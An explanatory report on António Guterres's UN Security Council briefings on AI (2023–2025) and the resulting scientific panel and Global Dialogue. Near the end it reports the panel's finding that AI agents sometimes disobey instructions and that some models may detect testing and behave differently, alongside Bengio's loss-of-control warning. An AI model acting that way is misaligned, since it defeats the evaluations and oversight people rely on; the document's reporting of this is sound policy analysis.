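# António Guterres's briefings to the UN Security Council on artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2025, and what came of them

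## The first Security Council debate on AI, 18 July 2023

António Guterres, Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), briefed the UN Security Council on artificial intelligence (AI) at three high-level meetings, on 18 July 2023, 19 December 2024 and 24 September 2025. He made two main requests: an international system to govern AI, which in 2023 meant a new UN body, and a treaty by 2026 banning weapons that select and attack people without human control. States responded to the first request with a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. By December 2026, they had not agreed even to start negotiating the treaty.

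The Security Council has fifteen members. Ten serve two-year terms, and the other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent and can each veto a resolution. Article 24 of the United Nations Charter gives the Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security". It can impose sanctions, send peacekeepers and authorise the use of force, and its decisions bind every UN member. It can also meet just to hear a briefing, which creates no obligations. Treaties and permanent agencies normally come from negotiations open to far more states.

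The Secretary-General has limited formal power. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, appoints him on the Council's recommendation, and *Chapter XV* of the United Nations Charter describes him as the organisation's "chief administrative officer". He takes part in Council meetings without a vote. He can draw the Council's attention to threats to peace, convene experts and publish proposals, but he cannot commit any government to anything. Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, took office in January 2017. His second term ends on 31 December 2026, the last day of the year he set for a weapons treaty. In early December, the Council had still not settled on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

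### How AI reached the Council

The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members, and the president can choose the subject of a showpiece meeting. Britain held the presidency in July 2023 and chose AI. James Kariuki, its deputy ambassador, told PassBlue in *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) that his government wanted a serious discussion of the technology's opportunities and risks, and of how countries could work together to promote its safe use. Britain also had its own agenda on AI. It had published a white paper on regulating the technology in March, and in June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that the country would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn.

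The July meeting was the Council's first formal one on AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview published the day before by What's In Blue, a service that follows the Council. Members had already held formal meetings on cybersecurity, on technology in peacekeeping, and on technology and security, and China, with Kenya and Mexico, had organised an informal one on emerging technologies in May 2021. What's In Blue also expected members to disagree about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI, and they did.

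Barbara Woodward, Britain's ambassador to the UN, set out the British case in a concept note, the short paper a Council president uses to frame a meeting (Woodward 2023, *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*). Her examples of useful AI were software that flags ceasefire breaches in real time, more accurate mine clearance, and Project Jetson, which the UN refugee agency uses to forecast where people will flee. The risks she listed ranged from deepfakes in elections to help with designing weapons of mass destruction. She also cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of all peacekeepers considered that false information severely affected their missions and threatened their safety. She suggested that Council members could champion good uses, give outside experts a platform and take account of AI in relevant mandates and resolutions, but she proposed no text for adoption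 and no new institution.

In June, Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) traced the idea for the institution to a group of AI executives, who wanted an international watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). OpenAI had suggested that such a body could restrict deployment of AI systems, vet compliance with safety standards and track use of computing power.

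At a press conference on 12 June 2023, Guterres said he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). When a reporter asked him to expand, he said he valued the IAEA as a solid institution built on knowledge that also had some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He also said that only member states, not his Secretariat, could create such an agency.

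### What Guterres told the Council

Guterres spoke first on 18 July, with the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, in the chair. His speech, recorded in the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), was largely about civilian technology. He said generative AI had shocked and impressed him. Printed books took more than fifty years to become widely available across Europe, he said, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. He quoted a finance-industry estimate that AI could add $10 trillion to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. He said AI could also help monitor the climate and speed up medical research, and that the UN was already using it to identify patterns of violence and monitor ceasefires.

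Guterres spent more time on the dangers. He said the UN's human rights chief was alarmed by evidence that AI can amplify bias and enable new levels of authoritarian surveillance. He warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on a horrific scale, and that the technical and financial barriers were low. He said AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and humanitarian operations. He discussed disinformation at some length, citing social media, which was built to connect people and was now used to incite hatred. He worried about accidents and malfunctions as well as malicious use, and called the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons, biotechnology, neurotechnology and robotics "deeply alarming". He also repeated warnings from AI's creators that catastrophic and existential risks might lie ahead.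 The speech was a survey meant to persuade the Council's fifteen members that AI belonged on their agenda, and he offered little evidence for any one danger.

Guterres then gave three reasons why AI is hard to govern. Powerful models are already widely available to the public, so any rule comes after the technology. AI tools can move around the world leaving very little trace, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents. And private companies lead the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies, so governments are trying to regulate something they mostly do not build. The lack of traces is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the IAEA, because its inspectors work by accounting for physical material. Guterres did not say what an AI agency would track instead.

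Guterres argued that the UN could build on existing work. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, had agreed non-binding guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons in 2018 and 2019. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The UN's counter-terrorism office had advised governments on how terrorists might use AI, and the UN's International Telecommunication Union ran a series of summits called AI for Good.

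### The proposed body

Guterres's central proposal was more cautious than the headlines of June. In his own text, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that he would "welcome calls from some Member States" for a new UN entity to support collective efforts to govern AI. He did not name the states. The executives who had floated the idea a month earlier had dropped out of the account, and the single model of June had become three: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) "or" the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). (The verbatim record has "and".)

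These institutions do different jobs. The IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. ICAO sets common standards for international civil aviation, which national authorities apply to their own airlines and airports. The IPCC's scientists assess published research on climate change and report their findings to governments, which are free to act on them or not. It has no inspectors and sets no standards for industry. A government that supported an AI body "inspired by" the three could have had in mind anything from an inspectorate to a panel that assesses research.

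Guterres said the body would help countries get the most from AI, reduce existing and potential risks, and "establish and administer internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". It would also gather expertise for governments, which in his view had a huge skills gap, and could support joint research on AI for development. Monitoring resembles the IAEA's work and pooling expertise is closer to the IPCC's, so the list did not settle which model the body would follow. He did not say whether it would have powers of inspection, whether companies would have to answer to it, or who would pay for it. Some of the vagueness was probably deliberate, since states would have to design the body themselves and a detailed proposal would have given each of them something to reject.

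For the moment, Guterres promised only what he could do alone. He was convening an advisory board on AI, with members from inside and outside government, to report on options for global governance by the end of 2023. The board became the High-level Advisory Body on AI.

He also previewed the United Nations' *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), which he launched two days after the debate. It is the ninth in a series of policy briefs setting out his proposals for the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders planned for September 2024. States had invited his input but had not negotiated the text, so it carries only his authority. Most of it concerns older subjects such as peacekeeping, small arms, sanctions and the make-up of the Security Council. It covers AI under an action on preventing the weaponisation of new fields, alongside cyberspace, outer space and biology.

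Guterres told the Council about four recommendations in A New Agenda for Peace. Each state should write a national strategy for responsible AI that respects human rights law and international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). States should together develop norms for military uses of AI, and involve industry, academics and civil society. They should agree on a framework for overseeing AI and other data-driven technology in counter-terrorism. By 2026, they should conclude a legally binding instrument against lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control. Separately, Guterres asked for agreement that human control over nuclear weapons should never be withdrawn.

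In the brief, Guterres raised the new agency only in the paragraph above the formal recommendations on AI, where he wrote of the "possible creation of a new global body" and asked states to draw on the experience of the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC in working out an approach tailored to AI. The weapons treaty has its own recommendation, with a date, so it would have read as the firmer request in July 2023.

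### Clark on testing, Zeng on human control

Britain had invited two experts to speak after Guterres. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, began by warning that governments could not leave the development of AI solely to private firms. He said only companies had the computers, data and capital to build the most powerful systems, and he expected that to continue. He saw two sources of danger. A system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. Developers also do not understand their own systems well, so users find capabilities, and faults emerge, only after release. Clark compared this to building engines without a science of combustion.

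Clark proposed that AI systems be tested, as people are before they take on critical jobs in the military or the emergency services. At the time there were no standards or agreed best practices for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety, which gave companies an information advantage over the governments meant to hold them to account. Clark argued that any sensible regulation would start from the ability to evaluate a system for a given capability or flaw, while a failed approach would start with "grand policy ideas" that had no measurement behind them. He did not mention Guterres's proposed entity, but he recommended a different order of work, in which governments would learn to measure AI systems before deciding what to require of them. Without reliable tests, an agency with the authority to monitor AI would have had little to do.

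Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that present-day AI systems process information without real understanding, so nobody should trust them as responsible agents. He said they should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries, and that humans must have "adequate, effective and responsible" control of every AI-enabled weapon. As an example of how control could fail, he described an operator who is nominally in charge but faces more information than one person can absorb. He also said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term.

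He suggested that the Council could set up a working group on AI for peace and security to advise it on its decisions. Experts in the group, he said, would find it easier to agree than diplomats. This was the only suggestion that morning about the Council's own structure. No member took it up in its statement, although China's ambassador said that the Council could study the use of AI in conflicts.

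### How the members answered

All fifteen members spoke. In their opening remarks, Mozambique's minister said that only humans, not ChatGPT, had written his statement, and Brazil's ambassador said that ChatGPT had written his first paragraph. The members disagreed about whether the Council should be discussing AI and who should make the rules for it.

Russia objected most. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the choice of the Council was "not obvious" to his government. He said the technology was at an early stage and the British concept note gave no concrete argument linking it to international peace and security, only trends that could apply to any field. He had asked an AI system about the link and read out its answer, which listed cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation as threats, but he took it as agreement that the link was artificial. His better argument was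 that the Council would duplicate existing work. A group of experts under the CCW already dealt with autonomous weapons, and a General Assembly working group dealt with the security of information technology. He said a proper scientific assessment of the risks would take years and was under way in such forums.

Polyanskiy also responded most clearly to the proposed agency. He said Russia was "opposed to establishing supranational oversight bodies for AI" and rejected rules that one country imposes beyond its borders. He wanted states to lead in regulating the industry, each under its own laws, and to reach universal agreements as equals. Guterres had described an entity that would administer mechanisms agreed by states, and it is arguable whether that counts as supranational. The objection still mattered because Russia is a permanent member and opposed outside oversight in principle, so changes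 to the agency's design were unlikely to satisfy it. In much of the rest of his statement, Polyanskiy accused the United States and its allies of manipulating online platforms.

Brazil and Ghana also doubted that the Council was the right forum, but their reasons differed from Russia's. The Brazilian ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, said that AI had developed mainly as a civilian technology and that its peaceful uses would probably affect societies most, so it was premature to treat it mainly as a security issue. He said the Council should be ready to respond to incidents but should not "overly securitize the topic", and that the General Assembly, to which every state belongs, was the best place for a long-term discussion. Ghana's representative argued that the wider membership had an equal stake in how AI evolved and that the technology would be hard to restrain without global consensus.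 He also proposed that states voluntarily notify one another about their AI-enabled systems to avoid unintended conflicts.

Others wanted the Council to do more. Malta saw an "anticipatory role" for it. Switzerland thought the Council had a responsibility to monitor developments actively, but should follow the General Assembly's lead on legal questions.

China was friendlier to the UN than Russia was. Ambassador Zhang Jun said that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study, and he backed a "central coordinating role" for the UN in working out principles for AI. He wanted people to remain able to pause AI at critical moments. He also wanted countries to be free to build governance systems that suited their own conditions, and he attacked "certain developed countries" for forming exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological progress of others. UN coordination appealed to China partly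 because it would give developing countries a voice in rules that smaller groups of rich states might otherwise write. Zhang did not go as far as backing an agency to monitor AI.

Earlier in 2023, the United States had proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, under which armed forces would keep AI systems accountable to a human chain of command and take steps to limit unintended bias and accidents. Its representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, encouraged every state to endorse it. The declaration was not a treaty, and the domestic guidelines for companies that he cited were also voluntary. He welcomed further discussion in the Council but did not mention the proposed UN entity.

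No member explicitly endorsed the new body that Guterres had said some states were calling for, though several governments asked for stronger international rules. Gabon wanted a UN regulatory framework with control mechanisms. The United Arab Emirates wanted commonly agreed rules "before it is too late", but without overregulation. Mozambique supported a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI threatened human existence. Britain proposed that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient, and promoted its autumn summit.

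The proposed weapons ban got slightly more support. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework and a prohibition wherever states could not ensure sufficient human control, and Malta also called for a ban. Switzerland favoured a mixture of prohibitions and restrictions. France and Japan supported further work on rules but, like Russia, wanted it kept within the CCW, which decides by consensus. The Council had adopted nothing when the meeting closed at 12.15 p.m., a little over two hours after it began.

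## The briefings of December 2024 and September 2025: military AI moves to the centre

Guterres next briefed the Council on AI on 19 December 2024, seventeen months after his previous briefing on the subject. The United States held the presidency that month, and Antony Blinken, its secretary of state, chaired the meeting with about a month left in office. In 2023 Guterres had talked largely about civilian technology. This time he spent a few sentences on mine clearance and predicting displacement, then discussed military uses of AI.

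Guterres said recent conflicts had become "testing grounds for AI military applications", according to the UN Security Council's official record, *9821st meeting* (2024). He said algorithms had "reportedly already been used in making life-and-death decisions", from intelligence assessments to the selection of targets. He named no army or war, and "reportedly" shows that he was relying on other people's accounts. Some members were more specific. Guyana's ambassador cited reports from the Middle East of drones monitoring civilians and sometimes attacking them. She and other speakers raised the use of AI in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

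Guterres thought an AI arms race would cause misunderstanding and miscalculation between states. He was most alarmed by the prospect of integrating AI with nuclear weapons. He also warned that deepfakes could set off diplomatic crises and unrest. He treated the industry's use of resources as a security problem too, because data centres need huge amounts of energy and water, and the rush for critical minerals was creating dangerous competition between countries.

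Guterres mentioned a new UN body only to recall that he had welcomed calls for one in 2023. He now wanted states to move quickly on the scientific panel and annual dialogue they had agreed to in September 2024. He also repeated his 2026 deadline for rules on autonomous weapons.

### LeCun's calm and Li's shopping list

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Council there was no evidence that current AI posed any existential risk, or even a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. Guterres had just said that AI content was "making truth indistinguishable from outright lies", but LeCun said predictions of a flood of AI disinformation had "clearly been overblown".

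On existential risk, Guterres and LeCun mostly did not address each other's arguments. LeCun based his reassurance on the limits of the systems of the day, which he said did not understand the physical world and "cannot really reason or plan". But the dangers Guterres had described, such as faulty targeting and deepfakes, do not require a machine that can plan. LeCun did expect AI to surpass human intellect, probably within a decade or two, but he was confident that it would stay under control. He said guardrails would shape its behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape people's, but he did not explain how engineers would make the guardrails inviolable.

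He wanted governments to help train free, open-source models in data centres around the world and to keep regulation from obstructing that work. He argued that many governments would never accept a handful of companies controlling what their citizens read and see. His employer, Meta, was a leading publisher of open models and stood to benefit from this policy. He told the Council that people had downloaded its Llama family of models 650 million times since mid-2023.

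Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and a member of Guterres's Scientific Advisory Board, wanted governments to invest in AI as well as regulate it. A few large companies and countries dominated the field because training took so much computing power and data. She proposed far more public investment, starting from an American pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers and government data. She also proposed a multilateral AI research institute, a network of hubs in which countries would pool money and expertise. It would do research and set norms for responsible development, although she did not say how it would get governments or companies to follow them. Li thought the scale of known risks, including bias and disinformation, was still poorly understood, and wanted a global research agenda before detailed policy.

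### The open debate of September 2025

Nine months later, South Korea made AI the main event of its Council presidency, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). President Lee Jae Myung chaired the meeting on 24 September, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. States outside the Council can speak in an open debate, and several sent a president or prime minister. The first sitting lasted three hours.

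Guterres organised this speech around four priorities, recorded in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He began with human control over the use of force. He said people must keep authority over life-and-death decisions and again asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons, now due "by next year".

He then asked for coherent regulation. Armed forces, he said, should put military AI through legal reviews, which check whether they can use a new weapon lawfully, and should keep humans accountable for what the AI does. He wanted more openness between states, particularly in conflict zones, and said AI must never make prohibited weapons easier to acquire.

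His third priority was the integrity of information in conflicts. He asked governments, platforms, the media and civil society to work together to detect deepfakes aimed at peace talks, aid deliveries and elections. Sharing the work among four groups left it unclear who would be accountable for a failure.

His last point was what he called the AI capacity gap. He said poorer countries needed computing power, training and more diverse data, and he had recently published options for funding these through voluntary contributions.

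Guterres closed by recalling that states had built institutions to deal with nuclear arms and aviation safety, the fields of two of the three models he had proposed in 2023. He did not ask for a new agency this time, but promoted the panel and the dialogue that the General Assembly had established the month before.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, contradicted much of what LeCun had told the Council. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts assess the evidence on advanced AI. If current trends continued, he said, some systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. He warned that a few companies or countries could gain overwhelming economic or military power, that malicious users could get help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and that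 humans could lose control of AI, perhaps irreversibly.

Both scientists expected machines to overtake people, but they disagreed about control. LeCun assumed that guardrails would hold, while Bengio said that nobody knew how to build an AI that would reliably follow instructions and avoid harming people. He said governments should plan for a loss of control even if the probability was small, though he did not claim it was likely. He wanted much more research on safe designs, international "red lines" that no developer may cross, and ways to verify that countries keep their agreements.

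By the September 2025 meeting, LeCun's description of the technology was already out of date. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, told the Council that anyone with a smartphone now had help with maths, translation and diagnosis that was better than almost any human expert. But Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said AI was not intelligent at all, because "it hallucinates all the time", and that nothing good would come of hallucinations in autonomous weapons.

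Yejin Choi, also of Stanford, argued that the field had put too much of its energy and money into one method, training ever larger models on ever more data, which only a handful of companies in a few countries could afford. She wanted researchers to design smaller systems that learn from far less data, as children pick up common sense by observing the world. *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, Mishra's report for the UN's news service, quotes her as saying that leading models "underperform for many non-English languages". She proposed public money for risky research, shared data and computing, and fellowships across borders.

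Choi said little about war, and her proposals mostly supported Guterres's fourth priority. They are also in some tension with Bengio's warning. Cheap, capable models would help researchers in poor countries but could also help someone trying to make a biological weapon, and neither speaker addressed this problem.

### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

Guterres's position on AI and nuclear weapons shifted slightly over the three meetings. In 2023 he asked states to agree never to withdraw human control over nuclear weapons. In December 2024 he said states must avoid integrating AI with them "at all costs". In September 2025 he returned to a narrower demand, that humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons until states eliminate them.

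If software analysed radar signals and warned a president that missiles were on their way, and the president then decided whether to launch, the arrangement would meet the 2025 demand but not the 2024 one. It could still be dangerous, because a leader with only a few minutes to act may have little to go on except the software's warning.

The two leading AI powers had accepted the narrower principle. Blinken told the Council in December 2024 that President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima the month before, had affirmed that only humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also cited the affirmation, according to a United Nations transcript of the Council meeting. The affirmation was a political statement, not a treaty. In September 2025, with Donald Trump in the White House, neither the American nor the Chinese speaker mentioned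 it.

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said that his country's conflict with India in May 2025 was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions against another. These drones circle an area before they strike. He concluded that AI lowers the threshold for using force and leaves less time for diplomacy. Asif spoke for one side in the conflict, and he did not say that AI had played a part in any nuclear decision. But his point about time also applies to nuclear crises, and he asked states to discuss the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons.

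### Military AI in the General Assembly

The General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on civilian AI earlier in 2024, the first from the United States and the second from China. Governments had discussed military AI mainly in smaller groups outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a guide from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). South Korea and the Netherlands had hosted one such series of meetings, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). In October 2024 they took the subject to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

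The Assembly adopted their text as resolution 79/239 on 24 December, five days after Blinken's meeting. The resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), affirms that international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The UN General Assembly voting record shows 159 states in favour, 2 against, 5 abstaining and 27 not voting. The resolution is not binding, and it leaves open what the law requires when, for example, an officer has a few seconds to approve a target that software has picked.

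Russia was the only Council member to oppose the draft in committee, What's In Blue reported. The Russian delegation said the resolution could fragment existing work, especially the talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW. It also objected to criteria for "responsible" AI, and to letting regional initiatives shape a worldwide discussion.

Guterres followed the resolution with a report in 2025. In September, he told the Council he had recommended "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI, and urged states to take it forward. The CCW's experts work on lethal autonomous weapons, but armies also use AI to analyse intelligence, plan operations and recommend targets to human commanders. A separate process could cover all these uses. Lammy and the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, welcomed the report, and France wanted states to keep assessing military AI under the Assembly's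 resolution.

The United States had voted for the draft resolution in committee in 2024. But its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the First Committee on 27 October, called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". The Trump administration wanted AI governance to respect national sovereignty and promised to resist "unnecessary restrictions" on innovation.

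### Russia, China and two American positions

Russia had doubted in 2023 that AI belonged in the Council, and it argued this more fully at the next two meetings. In December 2024 its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that AI was a global issue and that fifteen countries should not settle it among themselves. He pointed out that states had just agreed at the Summit of the Future on where the UN would discuss AI, and that they had not included the Council. He also accused the United States of writing rules for others and exempting itself. He gave the example of its decision eight days earlier to blacklist four Russian technology companies, one of them a maker of facial-recognition software, after it had sponsored a resolution that called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment.

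In September 2025 Russia's representative added that Western states were over-represented on the Council and could use it to protect their lead in technology. As in 2023, Russia preferred specialised UN forums for cyberattacks and weapons. The representative asked members not to mistake this for hostility to the UN as a whole, and welcomed the new panel and dialogue.

The complaint about membership is fair, and Brazil and Ghana had made a milder version of it in 2023. But the forum cannot be Russia's whole objection, because Russia also voted against the resolution on military AI in the General Assembly's committee, where every state has a vote. It preferred to discuss weapons under the CCW, where consensus allows a single country to block a decision. Nebenzia noted that the experts there had not yet agreed even on terminology, and he thought it premature to discuss rules of responsible behaviour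 for weapons that use AI.

China largely repeated its 2023 case against exclusive clubs and barriers to technology. It had its own reason to complain, since American export controls restricted its access to advanced chips. Fu Cong said in 2024 that the UN should become the "main channel" for governing AI because it was the most representative organisation. China disagreed with Russia about the Council's role. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, called the Council's role in governing AI indispensable. He wanted it to explore uses of AI in peacekeeping and pay attention to misuse by terrorists and criminals.

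The largest change came from the United States. In 2024, Blinken had argued that the Council had to adapt to AI as it had to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. He wanted its members to use their collective power to help "set, update and eventually enforce" international norms, which he called vital to lasting security. But the achievements he listed were mostly voluntary, including safety pledges by American companies and guidelines for armed forces that nearly 60 governments had accepted. He did not propose a Council resolution or say how enforcement would work.

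Nine months later Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the Trump administration. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes him as rejecting all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Kratsios argued that heavy regulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, making it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He saw worries about social equity, climate catastrophe and "so-called existential risk" as ideological obstacles to progress. Instead, he proposed selling complete packages of American AI to allies, who could use them to build their own systems.

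Kratsios accepted that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and destabilise relations between states. He offered national safeguards, under which the United States would hold its military and intelligence systems to the standards in American law. That gives other countries little assurance, since they cannot check compliance and the United States can change its laws. His attack on centralised control also did not apply to the bodies the UN was creating. The panel would assess evidence, the dialogue would meet yearly, and neither could give orders to governments or companies.

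### What the Council itself produced

The Council itself contributed little. In October 2024, two months before Blinken's meeting, Switzerland organised a briefing on how scientific advances might affect peace and security, and drafted a presidential statement to accompany it. Presidential statements need the agreement of all fifteen members and carry less weight than resolutions. In this one, the Council committed to considering scientific advances more systematically, but the statement covered science in general and set no rules on AI.

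What's In Blue expected members at the December meeting to cite that statement, along with a 2020 resolution and a 2021 presidential statement, both about technology that helps peacekeepers understand what is happening around them.

Several leaders wanted the Council to do more in September 2025. Poland's president thought it could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict. Guyana's foreign minister said that parties were already using AI to evade sanctions, and that the Council could use it to catch them. Pirc Musar made the most practical request, which was for the Secretary-General to brief the Council on AI regularly. She also said Slovenia would consider a step as modest as recognising that international law must guide decisions about AI. Even that would have been hard to agree in a presidential statement, because Russia did not think the subject belonged in the Council and the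 United States had just rejected global governance of AI.

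## From a proposed agency to a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue

Guterres asked the Council for less each time. In 2023 he asked for a UN body to "establish and administer" ways of monitoring and governing AI. In 2024 he asked for a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue, and in 2025 he asked for no institution beyond those two. Between the 2023 and 2024 briefings, his own advisers had declined to recommend an agency, and states had committed to the panel and the dialogue, neither of which would have authority over governments or companies.

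### What the advisers recommended

The High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The body proposed a scientific panel like those that assess climate change and atomic radiation, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. It also proposed a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a shared framework for governing AI. Its other proposals were an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

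The advisers thought states might later need an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. But they doubted that the IAEA was a good model. Nuclear programmes depend on specific materials, largely under government control, while AI has a huge range of uses and private companies hold much of the most powerful technology. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and hard to hide, and the advisers did not expect the same of weapons that use AI.

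### What states agreed to

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future on 22 September 2024, as part of a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. The compact committed them to the panel and the dialogue, but they still had to negotiate how each would work. Costa Rica and Spain led those talks, and the General Assembly approved the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025.

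The panel's independence was the hardest subject to negotiate. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. In the IPCC, governments help to define the questions and approve the summaries, which is one reason a cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year without that approval, so it can follow the technology more closely, but governments can more easily disown findings they dislike.

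Almost everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but Oweke noted that four of its forty members work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments were also wary of the UN because its agencies compete for donors' money and for control of AI policy, so they wanted UN staff to provide only administrative and logistical help. Oweke wrote that because governments could agree on little else, they passed a vague resolution that did not set out how the panel would decide its rules of procedure.

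The panel reviews existing research and can publish shorter briefs between its annual reports. According to its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, the dialogue lets governments and others "discuss international cooperation" and "share best practices and lessons learned". Neither body can inspect laboratories, write binding rules or penalise anyone for breaking them. The IPCC is the only one of the three institutions Guterres named in 2023 that resembles what states built.

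In the resolution, states also limited both bodies to civilian AI, although Guterres had made his original proposal to the Security Council as part of an argument about war and peace.

### New Delhi, February 2026

The General Assembly confirmed the panel's forty members in February 2026. They come from 37 countries and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. All five permanent members of the Security Council have at least one national on the panel, and the United States and China have two each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who had briefed the Council in September, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

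Guterres presented the panel on 20 February at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of meetings that Britain started in 2023. He said the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also argued, according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026), that if countries agreed on how to test systems and measure risk, a start-up in New Delhi could sell its product worldwide because the benchmarks would be the same everywhere.

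Michael Kratsios led the American delegation and spoke the same day. He repeated the position he had taken in the Council five months earlier, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). This time he also criticised the UN's dialogue by name, as one of too many forums with "a general atmosphere of fear". He told other governments that looking after their own people did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

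That leaves little room for a UN body of any design, since it would be symbolic without powers and would take authority from the state with them. Kratsios and Guterres also drew opposite lessons from nuclear history. Guterres had looked to the IAEA as an institution that made a dangerous technology manageable. Kratsios described nuclear power as the foundation of a future of abundance that countries had abandoned for decades, and he did not want the same to happen to AI.

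The two men were closer on technical standards. Kratsios announced an American initiative to develop standards for AI agents, systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. But he wanted industry to lead the work, while Guterres wanted countries to align their standards with guidance from the UN panel and dialogue.

### Findings without recommendations

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July. It covered evidence up to May, and Ressa said the members had written it in about a month and a half. The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI could do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, the best score had risen from 8% to 45% in sixteen months. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would obey instructions, and it found growing evidence of cases where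 they had not.

The panel also said that companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and that government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. It added that some models may detect when they are being tested, so a good result may not predict how they behave in use. The panel called the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments need evidence before they act but may act too late if they wait for it.

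Forty people from such different countries had to agree on the text, and Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel defined AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. That definition is hard to reconcile with the panel's own finding that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment. Governments often copy definitions from documents like this one, and a law that defines AI without mentioning its developers may be vague about who is liable.

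At the launch, Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. He pointed out that the American government had recently taken two leading models off the market and had let them return only the night before. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's job and would politicise its work and harm the science, according to a UN transcript. Ressa said the prescribing would happen at the states' dialogue in Geneva the following week.

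### Geneva, July 2026

States prescribed little at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended. The meeting ended with calls for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua did not report any binding decision, and Štandard's *Guterres Calls for Global AI Rules* (2026) noted on the first day that the organisers did not intend to produce a treaty.

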